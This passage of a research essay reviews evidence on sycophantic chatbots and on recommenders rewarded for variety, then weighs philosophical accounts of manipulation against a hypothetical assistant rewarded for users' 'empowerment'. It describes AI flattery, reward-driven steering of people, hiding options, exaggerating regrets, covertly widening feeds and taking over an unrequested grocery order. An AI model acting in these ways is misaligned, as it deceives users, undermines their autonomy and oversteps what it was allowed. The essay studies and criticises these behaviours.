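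Similar flattery appeared in a real product in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, so agreeable that OpenAI withdrew the update. OpenAI later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have contributed. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people come to regret listening to flattery, but it may not help in a case like Bob's, since he would be satisfied in the long term too.

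### What agreeable chatbots do to people over weeks

Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it agrees with people whether or not they are right. In the live-chat experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed a conflict with either a sycophantic chatbot or a less agreeable one. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right, half a point less willing to repair the relationship, and half a point more likely to use the chatbot again.

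Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most participants discussed personal matters every other day with a chatbot instructed to be agreeable, neutral or challenging, and a control group used no chatbot. By the end, people with the agreeable chatbot still asked friends and family for advice more readily than they asked the chatbot, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than in the neutral group. They were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 compared with 5.70). Both effects are small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation.

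People with the agreeable chatbot spent as much time with others as the neutral group did and felt about as understood by other people. They were no less intellectually humble and not significantly more certain of their views. But they felt increasingly understood by the chatbot over the three weeks. It kept no memory of earlier conversations, so the change must have been in the people.

In a separate test with 500 people, 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable chatbot after trying all three kinds. A company that trained on such choices would therefore reward agreement. The experiments show that agreement can change people a little, but none of the chatbots had learned to agree in order to change anyone.

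There is less evidence on longer use. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) reports that a four-week randomized trial by Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of the type of chatbot or conversation they assigned. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it. Heavy use may have caused this, but lonely people may also talk to chatbots more.

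Averages can hide rare but severe cases. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) mentions almost 300 documented cases in which long conversations with chatbots made people confident in outlandish beliefs. In its mathematical model, this can happen even to someone who weighs evidence perfectly. The person voices a suspicion, the chatbot supports it, and the person voices it again with more confidence. Someone at the end of such a spiral may be very easy to please, since they want only agreement.

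### Gaining on both scores

An assistant could both increase a person's effective empowerment and predict their behavior better if that behavior initially varies in ways that have no effect.

Suppose someone controls their home by voice. They have sixteen equally common wishes and eight equally common ways of phrasing each. The assistant understands two of the eight phrasings and ignores the rest. It then teaches the person four fixed commands that always work, and the person gives up on the other twelve wishes.

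| How the person talks to the assistant | Uncertainty about the next request | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Freely, with sixteen wishes | 7 bits | 1.81 bits |
| With four fixed commands | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| With sixteen fixed commands | 4 bits | 4 bits |

With four commands, the person is much easier to predict and slightly more empowered, but no longer asks for twelve of the sixteen things they used to want. Their behavior still varies, but only among those four commands. Capability-based power also rises, from 0 to 2 bits, even when all sixteen wishes still count as goals, because four certain successes outweigh sixteen unreliable ones.

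An assistant rewarded only for empowerment would get more reward by teaching sixteen commands, but a reward for prediction gives it a reason to teach fewer. Designers might add a prediction reward without thinking of it as a way to influence people, for example by rewarding the assistant for anticipating requests.

Both scores can also improve when they use different information. If an assistant persuaded the commuter to visit the four places in a fixed rotation, an empowerment score that left out the date would be high, while the visits would be completely predictable to a model that included it.

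### Predictable people and steerable people

Russell's argument is about making people predictable, but much of the worry about predictable people is that someone else will control them. A person is steerable to the extent that their actions depend on what the assistant does. For a single choice, steerability can be measured in bits by the mutual information I(U; A), where U is the assistant's suggestion and A is what the person then does.

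A strict vegetarian is predictable but not steerable. An assistant can predict with near certainty that they won't order steak, and no discount or appealing description will change that. Their choice between meat and no meat has zero entropy, and the assistant's suggestions carry no information about it.

A tourist who eats wherever their phone suggests is easy to steer but not necessarily predictable. If the phone picks one of four restaurants at random each evening, nobody who hasn't seen the suggestion can reliably guess where the tourist will eat. The choice has 2 bits of entropy, both from the phone. They would count toward the tourist's effective empowerment only if the record of the situation left out the suggestion.

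Assistants can also steer what people believe. Kosch and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues gave 1,506 people a writing assistant that favored one side of a debate. The assistant influenced both what people wrote and what they later said they believed. The direction of the change was predictable from the side the assistant favored, but not from knowledge of the writer alone.

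An assistant rewarded for accurate predictions can use a person's steerability by suggesting something and then predicting that the person will do it. It would correctly predict where the tourist eats every evening, whether it recommended the same restaurant each time or a different one. Recommending different restaurants would make the tourist's meals more varied but no more their own choice.

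## Diversity, novelty and serendipity as goals in recommender systems

Researchers have spent about twenty years trying to make recommender systems widen what people see. An online bookstore can recommend only Hermann Hesse's novels to a customer who likes Hesse. Each suggestion may be accurate, but the list is little help if the customer also likes travel writing. Designers therefore often reward recommenders for variety as well as accuracy. These recommenders are the nearest working precedent for an assistant rewarded for empowerment, because both can score higher when people do something less obvious. Companies have also tested these recommenders on very large numbers of people.

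Those tests are easy to misread because exposure, consumption and taste can change separately. Exposure is what the system shows a person, consumption is what the person then plays, watches or buys, and taste is what they would choose or enjoy without the system's prompting. If a music app puts jazz at the top of a folk fan's screen, it changes their exposure, and if they play it, their consumption changes too. Their taste has changed only if they still want jazz after the app stops promoting it.

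### How designers measure variety

The diversity of a list usually means how different its items are from one another:

diversity = 1 − average similarity over all pairs of items

In *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, Minmin Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) give a pair of items a similarity of 1 if both belong to the same topic and 0 if they don't. If Hesse counts as a topic, a list of five Hesse novels has a diversity of 0. Replacing two of them with a historical novel and a travel book leaves three matching pairs out of ten, so the diversity rises to 0.7.

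Novelty depends on how popular an item is. Zhou, Kuscsik and colleagues (2008), in *Solving the apparent diversity-accuracy dilemma of recommender systems*, use the formula

novelty = −log₂(share of users who have already collected the item)

An item scores 1 bit if half of all users have it, and 10 bits if 1 user in 1,024 has it. The formula uses popularity as a sign that the user already knows about the item. *Recommenders with a mission* (2020) explains that less popular content is more likely to be new to the user. A grocery store that recommends bananas will usually be right, but the recommendation isn't useful because customers already know about bananas.

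A serendipitous recommendation is both unexpected and welcome. Minmin Chen and colleagues score a recommendation 1 if the user responds well to it and its topic differs from every topic in the user's history, and 0 otherwise. The serendipity of a list is the average of these scores.

*What Is Serendipity* (2025) uses interviews to define serendipity as the experience of coming across something unintentionally and finding it fortuitous, refreshing and enriching. It describes one kind as "taste-broadening". Click records can show that someone engaged with a new topic, but not whether they found it enriching.

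### Novelty as a reward for improbable choices

The novelty formula has the same form as the reward that effective empowerment gives for a single choice when every choice leads to a different result. When the commuter who goes to the library on 1% of trips goes there, the assistant receives a reward of −log₂ 0.01 = 6.6 bits. A song that 1% of users have collected also scores 6.6 bits. Both scores are higher for less likely choices, regardless of quality.

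However, effective empowerment bases the probability of a choice on that person's usual behavior, while novelty bases the probability of an item on how many users choose it. Imagine a music service with four songs, where each user plays only one of them. If 97% of users play the same song and 1% play each of the others, the average novelty of what people play is 0.24 bits, the same as the commuter's score. If users are divided equally among the songs, the average is 2 bits. But each user still plays only one song, so their own choices carry no information. Rewarding novelty can therefore increase the variety across users without making any individual less predictable.

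Serendipity is closer to effective empowerment in this respect, because it compares each person with their own past. But a surprise counts as serendipity only if the person likes it, a condition that novelty and the three empowerment scores don't have.

Entropy also doesn't measure how different the alternatives are. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, point out that someone who divides their time between two Beatles songs gets the same entropy score as someone who divides it between a funk song and a Gregorian chant. They instead mapped millions of songs so that those that often share a playlist are close together, and measured how widely each listener's songs were spread. Channel-capacity empowerment has the same weakness as entropy. Sixteen trains to nearly identical suburbs count for as much as sixteen trains to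 different countries, as long as the passenger can tell the suburbs apart.

### What people think of more varied recommendations

Ziegler, McNee and colleagues (2005), in *Improving Recommendation Lists Through Topic Diversification*, tested whether people prefer a more varied list of books. Their program starts with 50 candidates and picks ten. The first is the book it expects the reader to like most. For each later place, it ranks the remaining books by expected liking and also by how little they resemble the books already on the list. It then picks the book with the lowest value of

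(1 − Θ) × rank by liking + Θ × rank by difference

where Θ sets the weight given to variety. Members of a book-sharing website each received one list and rated it, and 2,125 people completed the survey.

As Θ increased, people generally gave lower ratings to the individual books. But for one of the two underlying recommenders, satisfaction with the whole list rose to a peak at Θ = 0.4, where on average no more than three of the ten books had changed. At Θ = 0.9, it was lower than with no diversification. This pattern met only a loose standard of statistical significance (p < 0.1), and for the other recommender variety had no measurable effect on satisfaction. The study therefore modestly supports adding a little variety, but not maximizing it. It collected people's opinions of the recommendations but did not track what they went on to read.

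*How Serendipity Improves User Satisfaction with Recommendations* (Li Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger survey, in which users of the Chinese shopping app Taobao each saw one recommended product and gave their reactions. Of the 3,039 people who took part, 2,348 gave usable answers. People who considered the product a pleasant surprise tended to be more satisfied with it, even after accounting for how relevant and timely they found it. The link between novelty and satisfaction was much weaker (a standardized coefficient of 0.08, compared with 0.31 for serendipity).

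These are correlations between answers to the same questionnaire, so they don't establish that surprise causes satisfaction. But the researchers also randomly assigned people to one of four recommendation methods, which allows a fairer comparison. Recommending the product with the most clicks gave the most unexpected results and the lowest average satisfaction. People apparently didn't expect the app to offer them something so unrelated to their interests. The method designed for serendipity produced the highest satisfaction, but people also found its products more relevant and better timed, so serendipity may not be the only reason they were more satisfied.

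The benefit also isn't consistent across studies. Li Chen and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 475 users of a movie recommender, in which most kinds of serendipity were associated with broader preferences but none affected satisfaction.

### What happens to consumption

In a study of the music streaming service Spotify, Anderson and colleagues analyzed about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million subscribers in July 2019. For the vast majority of listeners, the music they chose themselves, for example by searching, was more varied than the music they heard through recommended playlists and automatic radio stations. People whose listening had become more varied since July 2018 also tended to rely less on recommendations.

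That comparison can't show what caused the change, because people may turn to recommendations when they want more of the same and search on their own when they want something different.

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that can provide better evidence about causes. For two weeks in 2019, 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service saw a shelf of ten podcast suggestions, which were not selected for variety. One group saw podcasts matched to each person's music listening. The other group saw podcasts popular with people of their age, gender and country.

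Personalized recommendations led people to play 29% more podcasts. Among people who played at least one, each person listened to a less varied mix of podcast categories than people in the other group did (entropy was 11.5% lower), but listeners differed more from one another. This resembles the music service with four songs, where tastes vary across the audience even though each person listens to a narrow range.

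The result for individuals depends on which users are included. Someone who plays nothing has an entropy of zero, and personal suggestions led more people to start listening, so when Holtz and colleagues included everyone in the experiment, average entropy was 21% higher with personal suggestions. Comparing only people who listened is also flawed, because the suggestions affected who listened. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened either way, and found that their entropy fell by about 0.1 bits. An empowerment score averaged over many users would have the same problem, because it could rise when inactive people start doing something even as active people settle into narrower routines.

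Results from other services differ. Holtz and colleagues cite a field experiment in which recommendations left the variety of each customer's choices unchanged or slightly higher but made customers more alike. In music streaming, *Follow the guides* (2021) reports that automatic and editorial recommendations can have opposite effects on the variety of people's listening, depending on the type of user.

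### Google's reward for discovering new interests

The closest match to an empowerment reward comes from Minmin Chen and colleagues at Google, who tried two bonuses in the reward for a recommender on a platform with billions of users. An entropy bonus rewarded the recommender for spreading its suggestions over more items. A discovery bonus multiplied the reward by four when a user responded well to an item on a topic they had not engaged with in the past seven days. Because this bonus multiplied the ordinary reward, the recommender got nothing for suggesting a new topic that the user ignored.

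| Recommender | Accuracy | Topic diversity | Topic serendipity | Users' enjoyment in live tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0.070 | 0.784 | 0.037 | (baseline) |
| Entropy bonus (at a strength of 0.5) | 0.053 | 0.861 | 0.033 | Slightly worse |
| Discovery bonus | 0.063 | 0.860 | 0.044 | Significantly better |

The two bonuses produced almost the same diversity, but only the discovery bonus made people enjoy the platform more. Minmin Chen and colleagues suggest that serendipity made the difference, though the discovery bonus also reduced accuracy less, which may be part of the explanation. Since variety alone didn't help, there is reason to be cautious about effective empowerment, which rewards varied behavior without checking whether the person likes the result.

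The live test of the discovery bonus lasted six weeks. Users engaged with more topics each week than the comparison group, and the entropy of their topics was higher. Both gaps grew over time, which Minmin Chen and colleagues interpret as users continually finding new topics to enjoy. But the recommender promoted new topics throughout, and it was also learning. Once someone watches a cooking video, the system can offer more cooking videos, so people could keep watching a wider range of topics even if their tastes stayed the same.

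In the training data, 19% of interactions qualified for the bonus when the system looked back seven days, but only 12% did when it looked back a year. So more than a third of the "discoveries" in the seven-day version involved topics the user had already engaged with during the previous year.

The published formula gives the recommender some incentive to change people. When a user responds well to a suggestion, the recommender gets credit for both the immediate response and the engagement that follows, and the bonus multiplies both by four. A new interest that leads to many more hours of viewing therefore earns a large reward. But a suggestion the user ignores gets no credit for anything that happens later. This removes the direct reward for the strategy in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, where the recommender showed users articles they rarely clicked on so that they would click more afterward.

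### Language models that propose new interests

A recommender trained on past behavior mostly learns how earlier users moved from one interest to another. Google's researchers have tried to overcome this limitation with language models, which have general knowledge about how topics relate. *LLMs for User Interest Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2024) describes an early version on a short-video platform. Google's Gemini model proposes a new interest based on two of a user's previous ones, and an ordinary recommender then picks the videos. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) adds a second model that accounts for how users respond. In live tests, both versions' recommendations were more novel and of better quality than those of existing systems.

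*LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a much longer viewing history. A model writes a short description of each user in ordinary language, summarizing their current interests and listing new but related topics to try. To keep costs down, this is done by a small model trained on the outputs of a larger one, which updates the description in the background for the user's next visit. In live tests on a large video platform, viewers were more satisfied and explored more.

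These experiments changed what viewers were shown and what they watched, but they don't establish whether viewers would still seek out the new topics after the system stopped suggesting them. Viewers can read the written descriptions of their interests, unlike the lists of numbers that recommenders normally use to represent them. If they could also correct the descriptions, they would have some control over the direction in which the system widened their viewing.

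### Whether tastes change

To find out whether a recommender has changed people's tastes, researchers have to stop giving the groups different recommendations and see whether the groups still choose differently. Holtz and colleagues followed Spotify users for about eleven weeks after the podcast experiment ended. The differences in how much people listened and how varied their listening was shrank quickly, and in some cases disappeared.

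This is fairly good evidence that two weeks of suggestions had little lasting effect on what people wanted. It is not conclusive, since Spotify showed far fewer podcast suggestions for a while after the experiment and then gave everyone the personalized shelf. During the experiment, people with personalized suggestions also played 10% more podcasts from other parts of the app, and that listening was slightly less varied. This may be a sign that the suggestions changed what they wanted, but they may also have found shows on the home screen and returned to them later through their library.

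The breadth of people's listening is also fairly stable. Anderson and colleagues measured how varied each person's music was in July 2018, relative to others who listened about as much, and measured it again in later months. The correlation with the July 2018 measure was 0.72 after one month and 0.56 after a year. This suggests that breadth is partly a lasting trait, though recommendations that changed little over the year could also have helped keep it stable.

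Experiments on political opinions have had similar results. For *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a video site that looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos and recommendations. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, they made the recommendations either balanced or slanted. This changed what participants saw quite drastically but had only limited effects on their opinions about policy. The exposure was brief, so the experiments can't rule out effects from years of viewing.

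The best sign that a recommender can broaden taste comes from *Exploring the Longitudinal Effects of Nudging on Users' Music Genre Exploration and Listening Preferences* (2022). Liang and Willemsen asked people to pick a genre they wanted to explore and to use a recommendation tool in four sessions over six weeks. By the end, participants' most-played songs on Spotify had moved somewhat closer to that genre. This measure includes listening outside the tool, so it reflects taste better than most measures do. However, people who choose to explore a genre may already have been starting to like it.

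### Why widen what people see

The most common argument for variety is that it makes users more satisfied, and the evidence for this is mixed. Companies also have a commercial reason to encourage variety. Anderson and colleagues found that, among Spotify's most active free users, those with the most varied listening were 35 percentage points more likely to be paying a year later than those with the least varied. Among the least active subscribers, the narrowest listeners left the service at a rate 30 points above the overall average, compared with 5 points above it for the broadest. They stress that variety may not be the cause, since people who love music may both listen widely and pay for it.

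Other arguments concern autonomy. People can't choose something they have never heard of, and a list based only on their past choices makes it harder for them to develop other interests. Researchers cited in *What Is Serendipity* argue that good recommendations can support self-actualization, helping people develop in directions they value. Self-actualization is also the most attractive argument for an empowerment assistant.

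Diverse news recommendations may benefit society as well as the reader. In *Exposure Diversity as a Design Principle for Recommender Systems*, Helberger, Karppinen and D'Acunto (2018) argue that designers should decide what diversity is for before measuring it. If the aim is individual autonomy, recommendations should help people make informed choices about what interests them. If the aim is public deliberation, people need to encounter opposing arguments and have some topics in common. Under a more adversarial view of democracy, recommendations should include marginal and provocative voices. Ten articles about ten different sports would cover diverse topics but serve none of the political aims.

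A public broadcaster could use the democratic argument to justify showing people things they wouldn't have picked. A personal assistant can't easily use the same argument, because the case for rewarding empowerment is that more options benefit the person who has them. If someone happily reads only about chess, an appeal to the health of public debate doesn't show that they lack power over their own life.

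The main objection is that a platform may widen people's tastes for its own benefit. Someone with six interests has more reasons to open an app than someone with one. Minmin Chen and colleagues measure the "long term user experience" partly by how often people return and how many occasional users become regular ones. People tend to return to things they like, but they also return to things they wish they used less, and a platform that judges success this way has no reason to distinguish between the two.

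Exploration can also benefit the platform. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) note that ordinary tests of exploration often find no gain in engagement, or even a loss. They argue that such tests miss the long-term benefit of a growing stock of content. A user who sits through an unwelcome video may help the platform find out who would enjoy it. Other users may benefit from this, but the first user has given up some time without agreeing to do so.

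The commercial interest in variety also isn't dependable. In the podcast experiment, the suggestions that most increased listening narrowed individual listeners' choices. A company that values variety only because it keeps customers would have a reason to drop it wherever narrower suggestions kept more of them.

### Variety without control

Recommenders that reward variety resemble empowerment assistants. Designers of both want to help people beyond what they already ask for. In both, scores can rise because a person changed, and a designer who watches only the score can mistake a change in exposure for a change in taste. The discovery bonus suggests that empowerment assistants might work better if they were rewarded for a new option only when the person welcomes it, but this would bring back some of the guesswork about what people want that empowerment was meant to avoid.

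However, people can consume varied items without controlling which ones they get. For example, a music player might have a single button that starts a song from one of sixteen genres at random. The listener hears genres with an entropy of 4 bits per song but has no influence over which comes next. Another player has only four genres and always plays the one the listener asks for. If the listener uses all four equally, their effective empowerment is 2 bits, compared with zero for the random player. A designer would choose the random player if they rewarded varied listening, but the four-genre player if they rewarded any of the three empowerment scores.

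Spotify's listeners heard more varied music when they chose it themselves, so better search and easier ways to organize a library might increase both variety and people's control over what they hear. If a recommender were rewarded only for the variety of its own suggestions, helping people rely on it less would not increase its reward.

Empowerment scores can also fail to reflect the benefit of a good recommendation. Spotify had more than 50 million songs in 2019. If each counts as a separate outcome, a subscriber who can search for any of them already has at least 25.6 bits of channel-capacity empowerment for the next song. Introducing them to bossa nova wouldn't raise that score, because they could already search for bossa nova songs. Effective empowerment would rise if they added bossa nova to a varied mix, but fall if they loved it so much that they stopped playing anything else. Capability-based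 power could reflect the benefit if the model of the person accounts for the fact that they would not have found the music without help.

Recommender systems are also a low-risk place to try broadening people's tastes. A listener can skip a song they dislike after a few seconds, and their reaction gives the system some evidence of whether they welcomed the suggestion. An assistant that encourages someone to try another city or career may wait years for equally clear feedback, and by then that person may want different things than they did when they took the advice.

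## Whether shaping people to empower them is manipulation

A recommender that adds unfamiliar topics to someone's feed may benefit them, but it does so without their permission. An assistant rewarded for a person's power to act would have an incentive to influence larger matters the same way, such as where the person lives and whether they settle down. Its designers could argue that this isn't manipulation because people end up able to do more. Judging that argument requires some idea of what manipulation is, and philosophers still disagree about that.

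Suppose the commuter has an assistant that helps with travel, shopping and news. It might do any of six things, each of which could raise at least one of the three empowerment scores:

1. Openly suggest a new route to the office and give its reasons.
2. Hide the usual route from the map so that the commuter tries others.
3. Teach the commuter to cycle in traffic.
4. Exaggerate how much people who settled down regret it.
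5. Take over the weekly grocery order, although the commuter never asked for this.
6. Add unfamiliar topics to the commuter's news feed without saying so.

### Four accounts of manipulation

Philosophers generally place manipulation between rational persuasion, which offers people reasons, and coercion, which leaves them only one acceptable option. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define it as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. The weakness may be a common bias, such as the tendency to follow a crowd, or an individual one, such as a particular fear. They count deception as one kind of manipulation.

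By this definition, hiding the usual route is manipulation if the commuter trusts the map and never notices, but openly suggesting a route is not. The news feed is harder to classify because the change is covert but may not exploit any weakness. The change would be manipulation if it relied on, for example, people's tendency to read whatever comes next.

Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. He borrows an example from Anne Barnhill in which a father repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She feels guilty and cancels the trip. In another example, from Moti Gorin, an office worker who wants a promotion tries to get a rival, a recovering alcoholic, to start drinking again. He drinks in front of her and offers her alcohol, and he doesn't hide why.

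Susser and his co-authors reply that in such cases the manipulator has usually tried and failed to hide the strategy. They add that people who know about an influence can take it into account when they decide. That seems right about many guilt trips, but it doesn't fit the recovering alcoholic, who can know exactly what her colleague is doing and still give in.

Robert Noggle's account concerns the state of mind that the influence produces. *Interpersonal Manipulation*, also by Klenk, describes it as the most influential account. On this view, manipulating people means trying to get them to believe, want or feel something that violates what the manipulator takes to be the standards for beliefs, desires and emotions. Iago manipulates Othello, for example, by making him jealous despite knowing that Othello has no reason to be. Because the standards are the manipulator's own, a friend who sincerely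 overestimates how many people regret settling down gives bad advice but doesn't manipulate anyone.

Some tactics that people call manipulative work by pressure instead of this kind of trickery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists continual nagging and threatening to sulk, for example. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), Noggle tries to unify the two by treating both as ways of getting someone to make a mistake. Trickery leads people to judge wrongly, and pressure leads them to act against their own judgment. The alcoholic's colleague fits this account well.

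A third group of accounts defines manipulation by whether the influence engages people's ability to reason. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016), counts an influence as manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective choice. Subliminal advertising is the standard example. Stricter versions require the influence to bypass reason, but these miss some obvious cases. A politician who quotes the Bible only to make religious voters think he is one of them is manipulating them, yet he relies on them to reason from what they hear. Sunstein's word "sufficiently" avoids this problem but leaves a great deal to judgment.

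Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. Manipulators want a certain effect and choose their means without caring whether those means show the other person any reasons for it. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he calls this "indifference" instead, because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan meticulously. The father in Barnhill's example might be indifferent in this sense if he would have said anything to keep his daughter at home.

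### How the accounts judge the six cases

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four marks of manipulation rather than defining it: an incentive to change people, intent to change them, covertness and harm. If the commuter's assistant learned its behavior because that behavior raised its score, all six cases involve the incentive and arguably the intent, but they differ in covertness and harm.

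None of these authors discusses the six cases, so the verdicts below come from applying their accounts. The last column gives the remaining two marks.

| What the assistant does | Hidden influence | Faulty state of mind | Failure to engage reason | Indifference to reasons | Covert or harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests a route with reasons | No | No | No | Depends on why it chose those reasons | Neither |
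| Hides the usual route | Yes | Yes, if the commuter thinks the road is closed | Yes | Yes | Covert, and harmful if the usual route was best |
| Teaches cycling | No | No | No | Depends on how it got the commuter to take lessons | Neither |
| Exaggerates regrets | Yes | Yes | Arguably | Yes | Covert, and harmful if the commuter wanted to settle down |
| Takes over the grocery order | No | No | Arguably | No, because it doesn't steer a choice | Harmful only if the commuter loses something |
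| Quietly widens the feed | Only if it exploits a weakness | No | Arguably | Depends on why it chose those topics | Covert |

Hiding the route and exaggerating regrets are manipulative on most of the accounts. The accounts differ more on the news feed. Someone who comes to like articles about astronomy has no faulty belief or desire, so the feed isn't manipulative on Noggle's account. But the reader had no chance to consider whether they wanted new interests, which counts against the feed if manipulation is a failure to engage someone's reason.

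The accounts disagree about the open suggestion, which matters especially for trained assistants. Suppose the assistant mentions a good bakery along the new route. The bakery exists, the commuter likes bread, and nothing is hidden. Klenk's account could still count this as manipulation if the assistant mentions the bakery only because doing so makes commuters vary their routes. This may be less strict than it seems, because an honest salesperson on commission also wants the sale but wouldn't lie even if lying sold more. Designers could test whether an assistant is honest in this way by making a misleading message more effective than an accurate one and seeing which it sends.

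An assistant can also mislead without saying anything false. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to stop another person from boarding a plane by telling them about real recent crashes. The commuter's assistant could similarly pass on true stories only from people who regret settling down. A fact-check would find no errors, but the commuter would overestimate how common regret is.

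Hiding options from people can be coercion as well as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues point out that a recommender has coercive power over people who depend on it for their options if it hides some results to meet its own objectives. Once a commuter knows that their only map omits a road, they are no longer deceived, but they still can't find the road.

Taking over the grocery order is objectionable for a different reason. The assistant made a decision that was the commuter's to make, though it didn't steer the commuter's thinking and the commuter might even be grateful. A system can overstep in this way without manipulating anyone, so showing that it didn't manipulate doesn't settle whether it behaved well.

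### Systems without intentions

Susser and his co-authors require manipulation to be intentional, and they write mainly about companies and campaigns that use technology to influence people. The designers of an empowerment assistant might not know that it hides roads from the commuter. In that case, either nobody manipulates the commuter or the assistant does.

Carroll and colleagues define a system as intending a behavior if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behavior affects some objective. This definition doesn't require the system to have a mind. Henry Ashton, one of the coauthors, has proposed more specific conditions: the system had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it.

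An assistant that plans with a model of the world, like the one Heitzig and Potham describe, could meet all of Ashton's conditions when it hides a road. It could have shown the road, it observes the commuter's trips, its model predicts that the trips will change, and its score rises. An assistant that learned by trial and error is harder to assess because it may contain no explicit prediction to inspect.

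Kenton and colleagues define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its behavior if its actions affected the world differently. This definition, which Carroll and colleagues also discuss, suggests a more practical test. Designers could train the assistant with a commuter whose habits never change and see whether it still hides the road, as in the comparison Kasirzadeh and Evans proposed for recommenders.

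Some philosophers think manipulation requires less than intent. Marcia Baron thinks a manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it. Klenk's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* focuses on non-accidental influence, which can include the influence of recommender systems and generative AI. Klenk's approach seems better for trained assistants, because the people they influence have much the same complaint whether or not the system planned anything, and a learned pattern that persists because it earns reward is not accidental. Dropping intent without replacing it would go too far, as Carroll and colleagues warn. An assistant that hid a road once while trying out random actions would then count as a manipulator.

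Noggle's account is the hardest to apply because it depends on the influencer's own standards, and it isn't clear that an assistant has any. Researchers could at least ask the assistant, in a separate conversation, how common regret is among people who settle down. If the answer is "rare" but the assistant tells the commuter "very common", it is misrepresenting its own best estimate.

The European Union's AI Act refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) recommends reading this word roughly as Carroll and colleagues define intent, so that a system needn't reason like a person to fall under the law. The technique must also cause significant harm or be likely to, so a hidden road or a wider news feed would probably not qualify. Carroll and colleagues add that describing a system as having intent does not relieve its designers of responsibility.

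### The argument from greater power

The designers' defense can be set out as an argument with three premises:

1. The influence leaves the person able to do more.
2. Whatever leaves people able to do more respects their autonomy.
3. Whatever respects people's autonomy is not manipulation.

If all three are true, the influence is not manipulation.

The first premise is true of the cycling lessons. It's false of the hidden road if the commuter can no longer get to the office, even though losing that road can raise their effective empowerment. Designers who use that measure therefore can't assume the premise is true just because the score is higher.

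Exaggerating regrets is a better test of the argument, because someone who doesn't settle down may really keep more options, which would make the first premise true. If the argument is sound, frightening the commuter with invented regrets is not manipulation. That is hard to believe, so one of the other premises must be false.

The second premise equates autonomy with how much a person can do. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an autonomous life has three conditions: suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence, meaning freedom from coercion and manipulation. Channel-capacity empowerment covers part of the second condition, and capability-based power also covers part of the first. None of the empowerment scores measures independence. Suppose an employer falsely tells someone that they'll lose their job unless they learn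 Spanish. A year later they speak Spanish and can work in twenty more countries, but the employer lied to them to control how they spent their evenings.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) makes a related distinction between process harm and outcome harm. Manipulation always does process harm, because it subverts a person's ability to deliberate. It also does outcome harm if it works and the result is bad for the person. The employee who learned Spanish may have suffered no outcome harm, but showing that someone gained power does not rule out process harm.

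The natural objection is that schools change what children know and want, often against their wishes, and most people think this prepares them for autonomy. Carroll and colleagues mention systems that choose the order of math exercises. Such a system has an incentive to change students' beliefs and would be useless if it didn't. If shaping people to build their later abilities is acceptable in a classroom, it isn't obvious why an assistant shouldn't do it.

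There are two replies to this objection. First, adults can already decide what to learn, so the case for overriding a seven-year-old's wishes doesn't apply to them. Second, good teachers usually let students see how they are being taught. Students can check a math teacher's proof, and once they understand it, they no longer have to rely on the teacher. A history teacher who invented quotations to make students more adventurous would be manipulating them, even if it worked. The objection does show that intentionally changing people isn't always wrong or manipulative, but not that making them more capable excuses any method of doing so.

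The third premise looks safer, but it is also disputed. Susser and his co-authors argued in *Online Manipulation* (2018) that manipulation undermines autonomy by subverting people's power to decide. If so, an influence that fully respected autonomy couldn't be manipulative. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, and that only empirical research can show whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. Suppose the commuter has long wanted to travel and the assistant flatters them into booking a trip. They may think it over, endorse the decision and be as capable of running their own life as before, even though the assistant would have flattered them whether or not they had any reason to go.

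Much of the argument's appeal comes from the ambiguity of "respects autonomy", but the second and third premises must both be true under the same meaning. If the phrase means leaving people at least as able to run their lives, the second premise is plausible but the third is not, since the flattered traveler still has that ability. If it means treating people as capable of weighing reasons for themselves, the third premise is plausible but the second is not, since the employer who lies about Spanish doesn't treat anyone that way.

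### Nudges, boosts and consent

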